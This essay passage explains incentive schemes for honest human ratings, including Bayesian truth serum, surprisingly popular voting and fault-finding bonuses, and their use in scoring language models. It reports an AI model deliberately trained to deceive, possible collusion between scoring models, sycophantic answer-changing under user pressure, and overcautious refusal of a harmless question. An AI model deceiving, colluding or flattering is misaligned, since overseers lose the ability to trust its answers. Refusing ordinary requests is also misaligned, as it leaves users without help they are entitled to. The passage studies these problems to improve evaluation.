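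The opinions of people who are likely to know better can also substitute for labels. Lehmann describes a 2021 experiment by Karger and colleagues with 1,284 participants from Prolific. One group earned more by predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with a strong forecasting record. This group's own forecasts were more accurate than those of people without such an incentive, and about as accurate as those of people rewarded according to actual outcomes. A developer could similarly pay evaluators for predicting what experts would conclude after checking an answer's sources, and consult the experts on only a sample of answers.

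### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed a scheme in 2004 that pays people for answers more common than the group expects. In his Bayesian truth serum, each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The answer earns

log( actual share giving that answer / average predicted share )

where the average is a geometric mean. Each person also earns more for an accurate prediction. Suppose that 65% of evaluators say yes, an answer is correct, and everyone predicted 75%. Using natural logarithms, each yes earns log(0.65/0.75) = −0.14, and each no earns log(0.35/0.25) = +0.34. An evaluator who dissents can therefore earn more than the majority, which could never happen if the developer paid for matches with a random colleague.

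The scheme encourages honesty because people's own opinions affect how they expect others to answer. Someone who thinks an answer is wrong has some evidence that others will think so too, so she usually expects more "no" votes than someone who thinks it is right does. She should therefore expect the group to underestimate the number of "no" votes, which means she should expect to earn the most by answering honestly. This reasoning requires a large group whose members start from the same background beliefs and answer honestly. The scheme rewards sincere opinions, whether or not they are correct.

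The Bayesian truth serum has had few real tests. Most studies told participants that honesty would maximise their earnings, without explaining the formula, so they mainly tested the effect of that message. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it works quite well. In one study, people who were only asked how much they would donate promised 77% of their earnings. Those who also received the message promised 47%, close to the 44% given by people who actually had to pay. In a 2011 study by Shaw and colleagues, laypeople judged the quality of content, and the message improved their accuracy more than paying them for accuracy did.

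The message isn't always true, since dishonest groups can sometimes earn as much as honest ones. Evaluators may also stop believing it. Lehmann considers the evidence for the schemes themselves "sparse and weak" and doesn't yet recommend using them.

### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the same two questions to combine people's answers instead of paying for them. Its rule picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. If 65% of people say yes but they predicted, on average, that 75% would, the rule picks no.

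One of their examples is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know it is a large and historic city, and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, and expect to be in the minority. Both groups predict many yes votes, so the actual number is lower than predicted.

The rule depends on the minority expecting to be outnumbered. Suppose that the 65% who say yes predict 80% yes votes, and the 35% who know better predict 66%. The average prediction is about 75%, which is higher than the actual 65%, so the rule correctly picks no. If those who know better assumed that most people shared their knowledge and predicted only 30% yes votes, the average would be 62.5%. The actual 65% would be higher than predicted, and the rule would wrongly pick yes. When nobody knows the truth, the predictions contain no evidence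 of it either.

The researchers tested the rule on 490 items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items for which people also reported their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. It cut errors by 48% relative to a majority vote for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, the one study with workers from Mechanical Turk. Those workers mostly predicted nearly even splits, so their predictions added little information to their votes.

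The results for art show how a majority vote can hide what some of the voters know. When an artwork was worth $100,000, an individual professional had about a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted this shared assumption once for each of them. In effect, the rule accepted a price above $30,000 once about 25% of them had voted for it.

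A developer could apply this to a language model by asking evaluators whether an answer is correct and what share of other evaluators will say it is. This might help when a few evaluators notice that a quotation is invented and expect others to miss it. It would help less with a mistake that seems obvious to those who see it, because they may assume that everyone sees it.

The method also needs many verdicts on each answer. If 30 evaluators spend three minutes each, one answer takes 90 minutes, as long as three of the half-hour source checks described earlier. The method is therefore most attractive when the relevant knowledge is scattered among evaluators and the developer doesn't know whom to ask. Rankings are harder because nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, and nobody can predict how often each will occur. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) uses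 only partial rankings and predictions to avoid this problem.

### Scoring models instead of raters

No published trial seems to have used peer prediction or a truth serum to pay people who rate language models. Recent studies have applied these schemes to the models themselves.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score one model's answer by how much it helps a third model, the "expert", predict what another model will say:

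log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer)

An informative answer should help predict other answers better than a deceptive one does, so answers can be scored by how much they help. Researchers trained a model with eight billion parameters to deceive, then trained it to prefer answers with high scores. It regained most of its lost accuracy, although the expert model used for scoring had only 135 million parameters. The results were worse when models of about that size judged the answers directly.

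Qiu and colleagues' main theorems don't rule out collusion between models. A shared misconception could also raise the score without collusion, because an answer that repeats the misconception may help predict other answers that repeat it. Models trained on similar human ratings might well share such misconceptions.

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used the Bayesian truth serum as a training reward. One model answered the same true/false question several times, and these answers served as the group of respondents. Each answer came with a prediction of the others. After training, the model changed its answer under pressure from a user 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Training used no reference labels or human ratings, so it avoided raters' preference for agreement.

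The researchers point out that the reward favours what the model believes, so it can make a model more candid but can't correct its false beliefs. A related scheme that also rewards rarer answers more reduced sycophancy too, while two schemes without this feature did not. Mytsyk and colleagues therefore suspect that the extra reward for rare answers, rather than the theoretical guarantee of honesty, produced the improvement. They call this a conjecture because they tested only four schemes on one dataset.

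### Raters paid to find faults

A developer could instead tell evaluators to assume that something is wrong and pay them for each fault they find. This might help evaluators who are reluctant to contradict a confident answer, because disagreeing would be their job. None of the human studies of language models discussed so far compared such evaluators with others on flat pay, so they don't show how many more real faults the bonus would uncover. The nearest comparison is the translation study by Freitag and colleagues, which varied the task rather than the pay and found that having professionals mark errors hardly changed the ranking they produced.

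The obvious risk is false alarms. If an evaluator earns a bonus b for a confirmed fault and pays a fine f for a false one, reporting a suspected fault is profitable whenever its chance of being real exceeds

f / (b + f)

An evaluator who earns $3 for each real fault she reports and is fined $1 for each false one should report anything with more than a 25% chance of being a fault. With no fine, she should report everything. Someone also has to decide which faults are real, and if that person wrongly thinks New York is north of Rome, an evaluator who reports that claim as a fault will be fined.

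Suppose 200 out of 1,000 answers are wrong. Ordinary evaluators flag half of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, while evaluators with a fault bonus flag 80% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones. A new model then gives only 100 wrong answers.

| Evaluators | Flagged, old model | Flagged, new model | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 140 | 95 | 4.5 points |
| With a fault bonus | 400 | 350 | 5.0 points |

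The evaluators with a bonus find 60 more of the old model's real errors than ordinary evaluators do, which is useful if the developer wants errors to study. But 240 of their 400 flags are false alarms, and they measure the ten-point improvement only slightly better. If an evaluator flags wrong answers at the same rate for both models, and likewise correct answers, the change she reports equals the true change multiplied by the gap between those two rates. That gap is 45 points for the ordinary evaluators and 50 for those with a bonus. To widen it, a bonus has to make evaluators check more carefully, because one that only makes them more suspicious raises both rates and may leave the gap unchanged.

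The rates may also differ between models. A long, specific answer gives an evaluator who earns a bonus for finding faults more statements to object to than a short, vague one does. A developer who used these evaluators' reports to choose between models could end up with one that hedges or refuses whenever it can, as InstructGPT did when it declined to say what a cannonball would do to a pumpkin. If the training raters had also earned a bonus for finding faults, they would have taught the model the same caution, and the held-out evaluators would approve of it.

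The developer can measure this bias by mixing in answers she knows are correct, some bold and some cautious, and counting how often evaluators flag each kind. She can require evaluators to support each objection with a source or a failed test, and have someone who earns nothing from the flags check a random sample. She should also include wrong answers that ordinary evaluators approved, to see whether the bonus helps people find shared errors or only makes them object more often.
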